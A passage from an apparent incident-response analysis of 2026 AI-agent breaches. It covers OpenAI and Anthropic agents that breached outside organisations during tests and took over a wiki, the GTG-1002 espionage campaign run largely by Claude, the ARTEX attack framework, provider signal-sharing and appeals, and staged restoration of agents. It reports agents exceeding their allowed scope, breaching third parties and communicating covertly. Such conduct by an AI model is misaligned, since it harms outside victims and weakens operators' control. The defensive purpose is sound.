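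OpenAI was also slow to publish another incident, in which its agents wrote about 17,000 posts on an almost unused German software wiki. Outside researchers reported it on 4 September, and the company acknowledged it a day later, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Its leaders had reportedly known for weeks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the company explained that it had classed the episode as misaligned behaviour similar to cases it had already described, whereas it treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident. To avoid this problem, staff can ask whether an agent has touched anything outside the company and, if so, tell the owner, however the company classifies the incident.

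Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude models had also breached three organisations during misconfigured cyber tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, at least three months after the first one. It later told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts since the Hugging Face breach and found no similar access to Australian government websites.

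At the inquiry on 6 October, Kwon apologised and promised immediate notice and regular updates (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). By the inquiry, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide, and it is searching its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. The company told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours (The News International's *OpenAI admits 'not good enough' response to Australia government hacks*). This is some evidence of improvement, but it is only one case, and how quickly OpenAI notified all of the more than 100 organisations would be a better measure.

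The company's framework for publishing such incidents, released on 16 September, sets a slower process for cases that affect a third party. This is reasonable for publication, since the victim may still have an unfixed flaw, but applying the same delay to the private notice would be a mistake.

### Why a ban may only move the attacker

Providers respond to misuse of their models mainly by banning accounts. The best-known case involves GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude for espionage. The group tried to get into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*. Anthropic said it detected the campaign in mid-September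 2025. Over about ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

Losing access to Claude, which did most of the work, must have disrupted the campaign. But Anthropic couldn't stop the group from opening accounts with other AI providers or running an open-weight model on its own machines.

By 2026 attackers had tools that made it easy to switch between AI providers. ARTEX, a framework that automates penetration testing, has no AI model of its own and connects to whichever one the user chooses. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) lists Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the options. In the attacker-run copies that researchers analysed, DeepSeek's cheap Flash models were the most common. An attacker banned by one provider can probably enter another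 provider's key and continue the same day.

Some attackers use other people's accounts. Amazon set up decoy systems that recorded what it thinks was ARTEX activity between 3 October and 5 November. According to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026), the agents looked for other people's keys to commercial AI models and used the stolen keys to pay for further searches. Banning the account behind such a key punishes a victim. The provider should revoke the key, tell its owner, and look for other stolen keys being used from the same place.

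Banning attackers is still worthwhile. Setting up a new account takes time, and the next model they use may be less capable or refuse more requests. Bans work much better if the next provider knows what to look for.

### Signals that providers can share

| Signal | What another company can do with it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's internet addresses and servers | Providers can search for linked accounts, and a cloud host can suspend the servers | Many people may share an address, and the attacker can change it quickly |
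| Payment and contact details | A provider can find new accounts by the same person | The card or phone number may be stolen |
| The standard text an attack tool sends to a model | A provider can recognise the tool under any account name | Authorised testers may use the same tool, and modified copies may send different text |
| Stolen keys | The provider that issued them can revoke them | The account holder is usually innocent |
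| The way the account works, such as directing many break-in attempts at unrelated organisations in parallel | A provider can search for the pattern even if every name has changed | A security company may do similar work for its clients |

The last signal is the hardest to express and probably lasts longest. Anthropic gave GTG-1002's 2025 espionage campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although the group used about as many techniques as a medium-risk one. The campaign stood out because an AI agent linked its stages, and Anthropic notes that MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue doesn't yet cover this kind of autonomous direction. A warning that only listed technique identifiers would therefore have made GTG-1002 look fairly ordinary. The sender should also include how many targets the agent worked on at once, how quickly it moved between stages and how often a person stepped in.

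Payment and contact details need the most care. Providers can compare scrambled versions of their lists and reveal only the matches. But simple scrambling does little to protect phone numbers, because a computer can scramble every possible number and look for a match. It is safer to have a trusted intermediary compare the lists and delete them afterwards.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum can already exchange such signals privately, but DeepSeek, whose models ARTEX attackers seem to use most, isn't a member. A provider can still send DeepSeek an ordinary abuse report, and should also tell the cloud company hosting the attacker's servers, which may be able to suspend them regardless of which model they call.

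### Wrongful bans and shared lists

Automatic bans based on shared signals would catch many innocent people, because attackers are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to attackers. A signal that flags 90% of the attackers' accounts and 0.1% of the rest would flag 900 attackers' accounts and 9,999 innocent ones. Only about 8% of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers.

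If the provider also required a second, independent signal that caught 90% of the remaining attackers and wrongly flagged 1% of innocent users, it would be left with 810 attackers and about 100 innocent users. That is a reasonable list for people to review, though it misses 190 attackers. This works only if the two signals are independent. An address and a payment card that both belong to the same university may flag the same innocent researchers twice.

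Providers acknowledge that their monitoring makes mistakes. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers whose agents run on its models, says that a flag doesn't establish that the user broke a policy, and that monitoring can flag legitimate activity. A second provider told only that OpenAI had flagged a user would know even less than OpenAI did.

Wrongful blocks can also hinder defenders during an attack. After the July breach, Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Hugging Face recommends choosing and checking such a model before an incident. Running the model in-house also keeps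 stolen credentials inside the company. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face trusted access. A provider could offer such access to any confirmed victim within hours, with limits that fit the investigation.

A shared blacklist with no appeal process would make one company's error much harder to undo. A security tester who lost an account at one provider would lose access to all of them, and it might be that none could say what the tester had done. An agreement among rivals to refuse a customer could also raise competition concerns, because the US exemption for sharing threat information doesn't permit boycotts.

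Providers can avoid most of this if they share evidence and let each recipient decide how to respond. Each entry should state what the sender saw, how confident the sender is and when the entry expires. A company that suspends an account should tell the user how to appeal, and decide the appeal within a day or two. If the appeal succeeds, the sender should send a correction to everyone who received the entry. Recipients need to record which suspensions relied on which entry, or they won't know whose access to restore.

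### Warning the attacker too early

If a provider suspends one of an attacker's ten accounts, the attacker knows that someone is watching and may delete files, change servers or speed up the theft. The provider therefore has some reason to watch quietly until it can suspend all ten at once, and investigators may want more time to identify the people involved.

Waiting to cut off an attacker's access has become riskier. The FBI reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, so a provider that watched for a day would act long after such an attacker had got in. It is usually better to watch for no more than an hour or two, and to cut off access immediately if the attacker is taking data or could hurt someone. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them over ten days, giving up some secrecy to protect victims sooner.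 That was probably right, because about 30 organisations were under attack.

Responders should warn victims before the attacker notices anything, and through a channel the attacker can't read. In July the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, so they could have read a warning posted there. A phone call to a known number is safer, and the written details can follow through an account the attacker hasn't accessed.

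In September, Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready. The agency's security chief planned to ask that neither side publish without the other's agreement. The portal was already offline by then, though the agency was still checking its logs. A short delay was reasonable, but an open-ended veto would let an embarrassed victim keep a breach secret from other organisations. A fixed publication date works better, and the national body can warn others privately before then.

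### The FBI's warning about ARTEX

On 13 November 2026 the FBI published a short technical alert, called a FLASH, about ARTEX. It gives defenders specific indicators and describes a general attack pattern, in which a tool automates the search for weaknesses. The tool is especially effective against systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals, employee apps and old services. Defenders can look for bursts of automated requests, unexpected changes to credentials or administrator rights, and large data transfers. The FBI recommends restricting access to administration pages, giving each application only the permissions it needs, and limiting how often outsiders can call sensitive functions.

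The FBI also asked organisations to report what they knew, including traces of the attackers' servers, and told them where to send it. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) adds that an independent researcher, MalwareMustDie, released free detection rules. Small organisations can load such rules into their security software instead of writing their own from the FBI's description.

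The timing was less impressive.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | A developer using the name "Autumn-27" publishes ARTEX on GitHub |
| August | Earliest attacks known to the FBI |
| October | Attackers use it against customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service |
| 8 October | The developer removes the original after reports of abuse, but copies remain available |
| Early November | Researchers count more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet |
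| 13 November | The FBI publishes its warning |

The public warning came at least ten weeks after the first known attacks, and 36 days after the developer withdrew the tool because of abuse. The FBI may have warned some targets privately before then, and it needed time to confirm that attacks in different countries involved the same tool. But a two-page description of the pattern in early October, without the full list of cases, could have helped many of the organisations attacked that month. Attackers would have learned little from it, because the tool had been public since July.

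Late warnings also make old logs more valuable. The FBI asked organisations with a connection to ConnectWise to check records back to at least 1 October, 43 days before the alert. An organisation that deletes logs after 30 days would already have lost the first 13 days of those records.

The ConnectWise case shows how easily numbers change as a warning spreads. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer environments. IBTimes UK explains that this is the number of environments where attackers tried to sign in. The security company Huntress confirmed at least 162 compromises, about 7% of that total. An authority should give attempted and confirmed figures separately in the first line, because many readers will see only a summary.

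### Restoring access

OpenAI's restart on 7 July is an example of restoring access too early. The company had removed the weakness it knew about, but had not worked out why its agents were communicating or how much they had learned. Since the second shutdown, it has approved each kind of work separately, with limits on network access and added monitoring. It did not automatically reopen even the lower-risk cyber tests.

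It also took OpenAI several attempts to complete the shutdown. By 23 July it reported that it had stopped all work with the responsible model family and locked the model files. On 29 July it found and shut down another version still running with little traffic. Before restoring anything, a provider should therefore check its inventory for forgotten copies, and an adopter should look for keys, scheduled jobs and connected accounts that could let the agent back in.

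An adopter can return an agent to service in stages. The hospital in the earlier example could first let its agent read referrals without sending anything, then let it send emails that a person has approved, and restore automatic sending only after the agent has resisted repeated tests with reworded attacks. Someone outside the team that depends on the agent should approve each stage, because that team will be under the most pressure to get it working again.
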